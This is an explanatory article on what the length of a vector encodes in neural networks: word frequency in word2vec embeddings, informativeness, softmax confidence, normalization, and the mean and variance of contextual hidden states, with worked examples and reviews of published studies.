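# What the length of a vector encodes: word frequency, informativeness and prediction confidence

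## What does the length of a vector do in a neural network?

A neural network represents a word, an image or an intermediate result as a vector, which is a list of numbers. One can picture a vector as an arrow with a direction and a length, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers who study what networks represent look mostly at direction, and count two words as similar if their vectors point roughly the same way. But length also varies, and in different networks it correlates with how common a word is, how much information a word gives about its neighbours, the confidence of a model's next-word prediction, or how clear a photograph is. Whether a longer vector means more or less of any of these depends on which vector one measures and where in the network.

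Representing text as vectors predates its use in neural networks. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) traces it to the SMART retrieval system of the 1970s, in which Gerard Salton and his colleagues made each document a point in a space, so that documents with similar content lay close together. The entries of each vector were word counts. A document that contains the word *a* twice, *b* once and *c* three times becomes (2, 1, 3). If the document's text is repeated once, the vector becomes (4, 2, 6), which points in the same direction and is twice as long. The length of a count vector therefore grows with the amount of text. In a neural network, training sets the entries, so what a vector's length encodes is an empirical question.

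### Norm, dot product and cosine

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vectors **a** = (3, 4), **b** = (6, 8) and **c** = (4, 3) have norms 5, 10 and 5. **a** and **b** have the same direction, while **c** points in a slightly different direction.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so **a** · **c** = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. It depends on both norms and on the angle θ between the arrows:

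$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}\|\cos\theta$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here the cosine of **a** and **c** is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine of **b** and **c** is also 0.96, though their dot product, 48, is twice as large.

Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, gives the usual reason for preferring the cosine, which is that length biases the dot product. The example supports this, since **a** scores 50 with **b** but only 25 with itself. Calling this a bias assumes that length is irrelevant, but if length carries information, the cosine discards that information. The network mostly uses dot products between a vector and rows of learned weights, not cosines, so a longer vector produces larger numbers downstream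 unless something in the network counteracts this.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The effect is easiest to see at the output of a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model ends with a matrix, the unembedding, that holds one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the last internal vector with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. In the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the internal vector has 768 entries and the unembedding turns it into 50,257 logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

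$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits (2, 1, 0). Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by the same positive number keeps the tokens in the same order but spreads their probabilities apart or draws them together.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
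| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In the middle row, the first token is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the second. Doubling the logits doubles the difference and so squares the ratio, to about 7.4. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

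Entropy, in the last column, puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's confidence by the entropy of its output distribution, with low entropy meaning high confidence. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.10 when the probability is split equally among three tokens. A model can be confident in this sense and still be wrong, for example when it gives a probability of 0.87 to an incorrect token.

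Doubling the length of the vector that enters the unembedding, while keeping its direction, doubles every dot product and therefore every logit (apart from a fixed bias per token that some models add). The model becomes more confident in the same prediction. By contrast, doubling the length of a single token's row in the unembedding doubles only that token's logit, which can easily change the ranking.

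Entropy describes one distribution. For comparing two, the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under P and its probability under Q, weighting each outcome by its probability under P. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. The divergence from an even spread over three tokens is about 0.27 for the distribution in the middle row of the table and about 0.66 for the one in the bottom row.

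Researchers studying word vectors usually take Q to be the unigram distribution, which gives each word's share of the whole corpus. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, take P to be the distribution of words found near a given word, and call the divergence between P and Q the information gain of that word. It measures how much seeing the word should change one's expectations about the words around it.

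### How SGNS learns word vectors

Skip-gram with negative sampling, or SGNS, is the method in the word2vec family behind many of the findings about word length in this sense. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, wanted vectors that predict a word's neighbours in running text. A softmax over the whole vocabulary would have meant a sum over 100,000 to 10 million words at every step. They replaced it with a yes-or-no task. For each word *w* and a real neighbour *c*, the method draws *k* random noise words *n* and adjusts the vectors so as to raise

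$$\log\sigma(\mathbf{v}'_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{n_i\sim P_n}\left[\log\sigma(-\mathbf{v}'_{n_i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_w)\right]$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pushes the dot product up for the real neighbour, and the second pushes it down for the noise. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 noise words useful for small corpora, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. Their noise distribution $P_n$ is the unigram distribution raised to the power 3/4 and rescaled to sum to 1. A word 10,000 times as common as another therefore turns up as noise only 1,000 times as often.

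Each word has two vectors, **v** for its appearances as the central word and **v′** for its appearances as a neighbour. The length of each affects the prediction in much the same way as it affects logits. A dot product of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 that the neighbour is real, and doubling the length of either vector raises the dot product to 2 and the probability to 0.88. If the dot product is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the same doubling lowers it to 0.12. Lengthening a vector therefore moves the probability closer to 0 or 1, but the formula above does not specify how long a vector should be.

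Length mattered less in the tests that made these vectors famous. To complete an analogy such as Germany : Berlin :: France : ?, Mikolov and colleagues computed Berlin − Germany + France and chose the word whose vector was closest by cosine similarity. The length of a candidate's vector did not affect whether it was chosen.

### Transformers and normalization

An SGNS vector is a static embedding, one fixed vector per word whatever the context. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also start by looking up a fixed input vector for each token, but they then add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. An attention layer, which moves information between token positions, computes a new vector and adds it to the token's current vector. An MLP layer, which processes each position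 separately, does the same, and the pair repeats, 96 times in GPT-3. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state. The token *bank* has the same input vector in *river bank* and *savings bank*, but its hidden states can differ after the first attention layers.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state in the residual stream, so the effect of that output depends on its length relative to the hidden state's. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state. This turns a hidden state of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 10 by less than 6.

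Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the usual designs rescale the hidden state. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, developed the original method, LayerNorm, to make training faster and more stable. Their main concern was recurrent networks, in which the size of the numbers tends to grow or shrink at every time step. For a vector **x** with *d* entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

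$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here σ² is the variance of the entries (not the squeezing function of SGNS), ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift for each entry. The sign ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm drops the mean and the shift:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

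In the earlier example, RMSNorm with γ set to 1 divides **a** = (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). It turns **b** = (6, 8) into exactly the same vector, which removes the factor of two between their lengths. Every output has length √d, which is √2 here. LayerNorm also gives length √d (before γ and β, and ignoring ε), and the two methods give the same result when the entries of the vector average to zero.

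Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm helps because it rescales vectors, not because it centres them. Across their tasks, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. They also tried rescaling every vector to length 1 instead of √d. On a German translation test with a recurrent network, that version scored 20.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 22.4 for RMSNorm and 21.7 for no normalization. One translation model is limited evidence, but the result suggests that length matters to a network even when all its vectors share the same one. Mathematical treatments often omit the factor of √d for convenience. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025), for example, treats RMSNorm as a projection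 onto a sphere of radius 1. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm.

The last of these steps, the final normalization, removes the overall scale of the last hidden state, so doubling that state leaves the logits practically unchanged. A model can still lower its confidence by adding length in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, because the normalization then shrinks the components in all other directions. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this. The rows of the unembedding are applied after the normalization, so their lengths still affect the logits. Ba and colleagues had noted more generally that a network that normalizes only the input to its weights remains sensitive to the scale of those weights.

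### Four things called "the embedding"

The literature uses the word "embedding" for at least four kinds of vector. Static word vectors, such as those of SGNS, are the oldest in neural work on language. Language models have token vectors, in an input set and an output set (the rows of the unembedding). Some models use one matrix for both sets, but where there are two, Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting the unembedding to be the inverse of the input embedding. They also note that hidden states are often called "embeddings", a usage they avoid. The fourth kind is the feature vector that an image network produces for each picture, and the feature norm is the length of that vector before any normalization.

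| Vector | One for each | Where its length acts |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vector | word | dot products with context words in training |
| Input token vector | token in the vocabulary | starting size of the residual stream |
| Output token vector | token in the vocabulary | size of that token's logit |
| Hidden state | token position and layer | how far later additions can turn it |
| Image feature | image | class scores, if the network does not normalize first |

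A finding about one of these kinds of vector may not hold for another. Word frequency is a property of an item in a vocabulary, so it can affect the length of a static vector over millions of training steps. A photograph that the network has never seen has no such frequency, so frequency can't explain why its feature vector is long. SGNS computes a probability directly from the raw dot product, so a result about SGNS doesn't automatically apply to a hidden state that a normalization step will rescale. Oyama and colleagues extend their result from SGNS to language models by arguing that the last layer of a language model has the same mathematical form as SGNS, provided that one measures the vector that enters the unembedding. The claim that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings could be true of a model's input vectors but false of its output vectors, and whether it is true of the hidden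 states could depend on the layer.

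## Do frequent words get longer or shorter vectors?

In word2vec's static embeddings, vectors first get longer and then shorter as words become more common, so very rare and very common words both tend to have short vectors.

A frequent word has a longer count vector than a rare word, just as a longer document has a longer count vector. Turney and Pantel note that the two words might still be synonyms, which is a reason to compare such vectors by cosine.

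SGNS has no such rule, since each training step can lengthen, shorten or turn a vector. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, report that early word2vec users disagreed in an online forum about what length meant. Some thought it reflected only a word's frequency, while others thought it also reflected how similar the word's contexts were to one another.

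### The curve in physics abstracts

Schakel and Wilson looked for both effects in the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers on theoretical high-energy physics, which contained about 3.2 million tokens. They trained skip-gram vectors with 100 entries, passing through the text 20 times. The vocabulary had about 44,000 terms, about half of which occurred only once.

The names of the months are easy to compare because nearly all of them appear in these abstracts for the same purpose, to date the school or conference where an author presented the paper. Their vectors get longer almost steadily with frequency, from 3.83 for *october* (11 occurrences) to 5.95 for *june* (73). The exception is *may*, which occurs 2,229 times but has the shortest vector of the twelve, at 2.23. Most of those occurrences are the auxiliary verb, which can appear in a sentence about almost anything.

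| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| *october* | 11 | 3.83 |
| *december* | 17 | 4.39 |
| *august* | 31 | 5.10 |
| *june* | 73 | 5.95 |
| *inflation* | 571 | 4.64 |
| *may* | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| *holes* | 2,465 | 3.41 |
| *black* | 6,011 | 3.24 |
| *one* | 6,440 | 1.82 |
| *theory* | 27,702 | 1.90 |
| *the* | 257,866 | 1.49 |

When Schakel and Wilson plotted vector length against frequency for the whole vocabulary, the lengths at any given frequency fell within a narrow band. The band rose until about 30 occurrences and then fell, with stop words and punctuation marks at the high-frequency end. The comma, with 84,595 occurrences, had a vector of length 1.41. The average of all the word vectors is a vector of length 1.37, so the vectors of the most common tokens are hardly longer than that average.

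Within the band, vector length varies with the kind of word. *Black* (as in *black hole*) is about as common as *one*, but its vector is almost 1.8 times as long. Schakel and Wilson labelled every word with its part of speech and found that verbs and function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, had relatively short vectors, while nouns and adjectives covered almost the whole plot. Proper nouns, which usually belong to a distinctive context in this corpus, separated clearly from function words once both were frequent enough. Some of the longest vectors among frequent words belonged to *inflation*, *holes* and *sitter* (from *de Sitter*, a model of spacetime), which all come from general relativity, a peripheral subject in this collection.

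Schakel and Wilson attribute the curve to a difference in how rare and common words are used. Rare words tend to appear in one kind of context, so more occurrences make their vectors longer. Common words appear in many kinds of context, which pull their vectors in different directions and average out to a short vector. This explanation fits the month names well, but the turning point of 30 comes from one small and unusually uniform corpus. The training settings also made word2vec skip many occurrences of the most common words at random, so it is harder to isolate the effect of frequency on those words.

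### Separating frequency from context

A scatter plot compares different words. *The* is more frequent than *inflation* and also appears in more varied contexts, so we can't tell from the plot which difference makes the vector for *the* shorter. In a follow-up, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) edited the corpus before training so that they could vary one property and hold the other fixed.

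They trained vectors on 463,000 Wikipedia pages containing 482 million words, using CBOW (continuous bag-of-words), the other word2vec method. CBOW predicts a word from the words around it, which is the reverse of skip-gram's task. They turned off the random skipping of common words.

For the frequency experiment, Wilson and Schakel split words into copies. They would replace each occurrence of *cat*, for example, with one of up to 20 invented words, CAT_1, CAT_2 and so on, chosen at random. CAT_1 gets about half of the occurrences, CAT_2 a quarter and CAT_3 an eighth. Because the copies are assigned at random, they appear in roughly the same contexts and differ only in frequency. The experiment used *the* and eight randomly chosen words that each occurred at least 10,000 times, among them *lawsuit*, *squad* and *protestant*. They dropped any copy with fewer than 128 occurrences, which left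 six copies of *protestant* and 18 of *the*.

They also inserted a meaningless word, VOID, at random through the text until it made up 0.5% of all words, and split it in the same way. The words near VOID follow the unigram distribution, so VOID gives no information about its neighbours.

For a fixed set of contexts, vectors got longer with frequency. Wilson and Schakel describe the relation as approximately linear, with a slope that depends on the word. The lines for different words rarely crossed, so a word with a longer vector than another at one frequency usually had the longer vector at other frequencies too. The copies of VOID, by contrast, all had a length of about 2.5. The rarer copies did not yet share a common direction, and Wilson and Schakel left them out of their further analysis. If frequency itself shortened vectors, the more common copies would have had shorter vectors, so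 the falling part of the curve must have another cause.

In the noise experiment, Wilson and Schakel held frequency constant and varied the contexts. They split each of eight other words, such as *bridges*, *jobs* and *community*, into seven copies, then inserted extra occurrences of most copies at random places in the corpus so that all seven were equally frequent. Here is the design for a word with 1,000 occurrences.

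| Copy | Original contexts | Random contexts | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 238 | 48 | 17% |
| 3 | 190 | 95 | 33% |
| 4 | 143 | 143 | 50% |
| 5 | 95 | 190 | 67% |
| 6 | 48 | 238 | 83% |
| 7 | 0 | 286 | 100% |

Vector length fell roughly linearly as the share of noise rose, and the slope again depended on the word. The direction changed much less at first. Copies that kept some original contexts still pointed roughly the same way as the copy without noise, but the copy with only random contexts was almost perpendicular to it.

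In ordinary text, a more common word has more training examples, which lengthens its vector, but it usually also appears in more varied contexts, which shortens it. Vector length would rise and then fall with frequency if the effect of variety started to outweigh that of frequency at some point. The experiments make this explanation plausible but don't test it directly, because they changed only a handful of words and never reproduced the whole curve. They also used CBOW with one main group of settings, whereas the curve came from skip-gram.

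Like SGNS, CBOW learns two vectors for each word, an input vector and an output vector, which is used when the word is the one to predict. The results above are for the input vectors. Wilson and Schakel report that the output vectors have very different properties, and leave the reasons open.

Scaling all the vectors to length 1 would not entirely remove the influence of frequency, because the copies of *the* also changed direction as they became rarer. Their cosine similarity to THE_1 fell steadily from one copy to the next, even though their contexts were the same.

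### Larger corpora and other methods

A larger corpus gave a similar curve. *Unsupervised Learning of Sentence Embeddings using Compositional n-Gram Features* (2017) describes Sent2Vec, a relative of CBOW that represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, so longer vectors have more influence. After training on 0.9 billion words of books, about 280 times as much text as the physics abstracts, Sent2Vec had short vectors for both frequent and rare words. The paper compares this pattern to Hans Peter Luhn's 1958 hypothesis that words of middling frequency are the most useful for telling texts apart.

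Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, predicted a steady rise instead. They start from a mathematical model of how text arises. A topic vector **c** of length 1 wanders slowly through space, and at each moment the probability of a word *w* is proportional to exp(**c** · **v**_w). A long word vector has large positive dot products with some topics and large negative ones with others, and the exponential favours the positive ones. Dot products of 1 and −1 give exponentials that average about 1.5, while 2 and −2 give an average of about 3.8. A word with a longer vector is therefore more common overall. If the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, the model gives

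$$\log p(w) \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{v}_w\|^2}{2d} - \log Z$$

where *p*(*w*) is the word's share of the corpus, *d* is the number of entries in each vector and *Z* is a constant. Squared length should then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency, and should never fall. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) extends the prediction to vectors for separate word senses, so that the more common sense of *bank* would have the longer vector.

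Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using the 68,430 words that occurred at least 1,000 times. They found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and log frequency, and the relation was tighter among frequent words, where the physics abstracts showed a decline. However, they had trained these vectors with an objective derived from the same model as the prediction, which makes the agreement less surprising. For vectors from skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe, the correlation was "much weaker". They suggest that those methods have more free parameters, which let the vectors take on other properties. The comparison suggests that the training method can determine whether the most frequent words have long or short vectors, but it does not refute the rise-and-fall curve for word2vec, because such a curve would also produce a weak linear correlation.

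GloVe, which fits its vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts, might follow a different pattern. Schakel and Wilson named it as an open question. GloVe also learns a separate number for each word, called a bias, and *Swivel* (2016), which introduces a competing method, reports that these biases correlate strongly with word frequency. If the bias already accounts for how common a word is, the length of the vector doesn't have to. The weak correlation that Arora and colleagues found for GloVe is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it.

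The evidence for fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses pieces of words, is indirect. Oyama and colleagues examined ready-made fastText vectors and vectors from a Wikipedia corpus, but they were testing the link between length and information gain, not how length varies with frequency. They also warn that sampling error in the vectors of rare words can create a spurious relation between length and frequency, so part of the curve's shape among the rarest words could be an artefact. Wilson and Schakel's experiment is better evidence that frequency lengthens vectors, because the copies it used all occurred at least 128 times.

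*Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) extracts static vectors from a network that encodes whole sentences and measures their lengths for the 10,000 most frequent words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts from various domains. The correlation between vector length and frequency rank was 0.39, and it rose to 0.49 after two further processing steps. Since rank 1 is the most common word, a positive correlation means that more common words tend to have shorter vectors. Proper nouns had the longest vectors on average at every stage, much as in the physics abstracts. The sample contains only frequent words, so these figures cover only the part of the curve where vectors get shorter as frequency increases.

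### Token vectors in a language model

Some token vectors in language models follow a similar curve. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One version uses a single matrix for its input and output token vectors, and the other uses separate matrices. After 20 billion tokens of training, the separate output vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, but shorter again for very frequent tokens. The vectors in the shared matrix followed the same pattern.

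The separate input vectors showed no such curve. Their lengths stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they started, because the vectors had changed little by then. Even after twice as much training, their average cosine with their starting values was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. A curve could still develop later in training. Lopardo and colleagues studied one training run per version and call their comparison of lengths qualitative. Their figure of 10,000 occurrences can't be compared with the 30 from the physics abstracts, because the counts come from different bodies of text.

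*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) takes it as established that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. In OLMo-1B's output vectors, this holds only for tokens more frequent than those at the peak. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 model families, the paper measures a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and a token vector's average distance from a central point. That distance measures how tightly vectors cluster, and a vector can be close to a central point and still be long. Even a correlation of −0.5 between log frequency and length could occur if length rose with frequency among the rarer tokens.

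## Does a word with many uses get a shorter vector?

The average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. If a word's vector is an average over the word's uses, varied uses should therefore make it shorter. This argument holds exactly for averages computed directly from a transformer's hidden states. For static embeddings it is an approximation, and most of the evidence for it concerns direction, not length.

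### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a word has several senses with vectors **s**₁, **s**₂ and so on, and sense *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the word's occurrences. If the word's vector **v** is the weighted mean of its sense vectors, its squared length is

$$\|\mathbf{v}\|^2=\sum_i p_i^2\,\|\mathbf{s}_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j$$

When the sense vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the second sum is zero. With *n* equally common senses, the first sum has *n* terms of 1/*n*², so the word's vector has length 1/√*n*. That is 0.71 for two senses, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten.

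Senses that are unequally common shorten the vector less than equally common ones. If one sense accounts for 90% of the occurrences and another for 10%, the length is √(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.91. If a word has five senses, and one accounts for 96% of its uses and the others for 1% each, the length is 0.96. That is longer than the vector of a word with two equally common senses, so the number of senses listed in a dictionary doesn't determine the length.

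Related senses also shorten the vector less than unrelated ones. If every pair of senses has a cosine of 0.5, two equally common senses give a length of 0.87 and ten give 0.74. As the number of senses grows, the length approaches 0.71.

All of this compares a word's vector with the vectors of its own senses. Other factors, such as rarity, can still give a word with a single sense a shorter vector than an ambiguous word.

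### Are static vectors averages of senses?

The training objectives of SGNS and GloVe do not mention senses, so the premise needs support. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, derive it from a variant of their model in which a topic vector wanders through space. They imagine labelling each occurrence of *tie* as the garment, the drawn match or another sense, and then training a separate vector for each label. For two senses that occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times, the theorem gives

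$$\mathbf{v}\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,\mathbf{s}_1+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,\mathbf{s}_2$$

as the corpus grows without limit. In the model, one can obtain any word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a linear map, which is the same for every word. The average over all occurrences of *tie* is the weighted mean of the averages for its senses, and a linear map preserves weighted means.

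The average context vectors had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the actual GloVe vectors, but after applying a fitted map, the cosine was 0.94 to 0.96 for words left out of the fitting. Since the map shrinks some directions more than others, one can't read the length of a word's vector directly from the spread of its contexts.

To test the theorem, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the invented word. They already had vectors for its two "senses" from the original text. With ten pairs, the predicted and trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

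For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. They then measured the cosine between each word's vector and the space of all weighted sums of its sense vectors. The average was between 0.72 and 0.76 for each of three training methods. A random vector with 300 entries would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space formed by three other random vectors.

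These cosines don't measure length. Arora and colleagues also report the squared distance between the predicted and trained vectors, divided by the squared length of the prediction. For GloVe with ten pairs, this ratio averaged 0.29. If every trained vector had had exactly the predicted length, a cosine of 0.91 would have given 0.18, so at least some lengths differed from the prediction, but the figures don't show whether they were longer or shorter.

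The direction matters because the group's earlier formula, in which squared length rises with log frequency, conflicts with the averaging argument. An invented word is more common than either word it replaces, so by that formula its vector should be longer than both of theirs, but a weighted mean of two vectors can't be longer than the longer one. Wilson and Schakel's noise experiment is more direct evidence that varied contexts shorten a static vector, because it held frequency fixed.

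### Averaging hidden states

With hidden states, one can compute the mean over a token's occurrences instead of assuming that training produces it. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, describe the hidden states of each token at a given layer with three numbers. *Q* is the average squared length of the individual states, *M* is the squared length of their mean **μ**, and *V* is their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. Expanding the square in the definition of *V* gives

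$$V=\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2-2\,\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{x}+\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2=Q-M$$

and therefore *Q* = *M* + *V*. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, *Q* is 1, and *M* and *V* are each 0.5.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira ran 739,106 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books, through six models. Four were the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words, and the other two were the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Each model produced about 12 million hidden states per layer, for about 24,000 different tokens. These are some of the values from the sixth layer of BERT-base, ordered from the longest mean to the shortest:

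| Token | Occurrences | *Q* | *M* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *winked* | 229 | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |
| *eagerly* | 122 | 488.0 | 380.4 | 107.6 |
| *because* | 8,484 | 471.2 | 334.7 | 136.5 |
| *department* | 233 | 487.0 | 303.7 | 183.3 |
| *his* | 94,718 | 441.0 | 273.9 | 167.1 |
| *passes* | 118 | 490.9 | 266.6 | 224.3 |
| *once* | 5,022 | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |

The individual hidden states of *once* and *winked* have almost the same typical length, about 22. The mean vector of *once* has a length of 15.5, or 0.70 of that typical length, and the mean vector of *winked* has a length of 20.1, or 0.91. These ratios are close to the earlier results for two equally common senses and for a 90/10 mix, respectively. But the ratio of 0.70 doesn't show that *once* has two unrelated senses, because many moderately different contexts would give the same value.

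Frequency doesn't explain all of the differences in the table. *Department* and *winked* are about equally common, yet *department* has a much shorter mean. *His* is almost 19 times as common as *once* and has a longer mean.

### How much of the trade-off is arithmetic?

In the middle layer of RoBERTa-large, a straight line fitted to the plot of *V* against *M* has a slope of −1.008 and an R² of 0.999, so it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in *V*. Most of this relationship comes from normalization. It therefore doesn't establish a law that words with weaker meanings vary more, even if a long mean is a sign of strong meaning, as Yamagiwa and Shimodaira interpret it.

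BERT and RoBERTa apply LayerNorm at the end of each layer, which rescales the hidden states used in the study. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira show that, under idealized assumptions, *Q* is then close to ‖γ‖² + ‖β‖² for every token, where γ and β are LayerNorm's learned scale and shift. If *Q* is constant, plotting *V* = *Q* − *M* against *M* gives a straight line with a slope of −1, whatever the words mean. The high R² reflects how constant *Q* is and would be just as high if the model had assigned *M* to tokens at random.

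GPT-2 instead normalizes the input to each attention or MLP layer and leaves the residual stream unscaled. Its slope was about −0.2 at its steepest, and its R² reached only about 0.5. Because *Q* is the sum of *M* and *V*, a slope of −0.2 means that *Q* rises by about 0.8 for each unit of *M*. A longer mean in GPT-2 therefore reflects longer individual hidden states more than tighter clustering. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira suggest that the weaker trade-off in GPT-2 is a sign that BERT's constraint fits something real about language, but a slope of −0.2 is limited support for this.

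Normalization fixes only the total, *Q*, so how each token divides it between *M* and *V* is an empirical finding. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, *Q* hardly changes with log frequency, while *M* falls and *V* rises. *M* and *V* generally followed the same trends in every layer of all six models. More common tokens therefore tend to have more varied hidden states and shorter means, although the table shows large exceptions.

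Part of this trend among the rarest tokens is a sampling effect. A token that occurs once has *M* equal to *Q* and *V* equal to 0, however varied its uses would be in a larger corpus. With *n* independent occurrences, *M* is too high on average by the true variance divided by *n*. For a token with ten occurrences and a true variance of 200, that adds an average of 20 to an *M* of perhaps 300. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira fitted their lines to tokens with 10 to 100,000 occurrences, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

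Averaging causes another artefact when a model splits a word into several tokens and a researcher represents the word by the mean of the tokens' hidden states. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that words split into more tokens had shorter vectors, especially in the early layers, so they analysed single tokens.

### Using the mean to detect changes in meaning

Nagata, Takamura and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Matters*, use the length of the mean vector to find words whose range of uses differs between two corpora. They scale each hidden state from BERT's final layer to length 1, so only its direction matters. *Q* is then 1, and the mean vector's length *l* is between 0 and 1, with smaller values for more varied uses.

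Rather than compare the lengths directly, they estimate how tightly the directions cluster. They assume that a word's directions follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its concentration κ is larger for tighter clusters, and an approximate estimate is

$$\kappa\approx\frac{l\,(d-l^2)}{1-l^2}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. Mean lengths of 0.71 and 0.91 differ by a factor of about 1.3, but the corresponding concentrations differ by a factor of about 3.6. The score for a word is the logarithm of the ratio between its concentrations in the two corpora.

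In American texts from the 1800s and the 2000s, *trigger* was one of the words whose range had widened most. The older texts often use it as a noun for part of a gun, and the newer ones also use it as a verb meaning "to cause". On a standard test with 37 English words, the method correctly classified 27 (73.0%) as changed or unchanged, equal to the best system in the original competition. Comparing the directions of the two mean vectors classified 23 correctly (62.2%). A difference of four words is weak evidence that length is the better signal. Length can also miss a change if a word exchanges one narrow meaning for another, because both mean vectors would be long.

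The length of the mean vector also depends on things that have little to do with meaning. An earlier version of the work, *Contextualized Word Vector-based Methods for Discovering Semantic Differences* (2023), compared essays by native speakers and learners of English. Many learners had copied an essay prompt about banning smoking, which made the contexts of *completely* and *country* repetitive and lengthened those words' mean vectors. In the texts from the 1800s, transcription errors such as *coma* for *come* shortened mean vectors.

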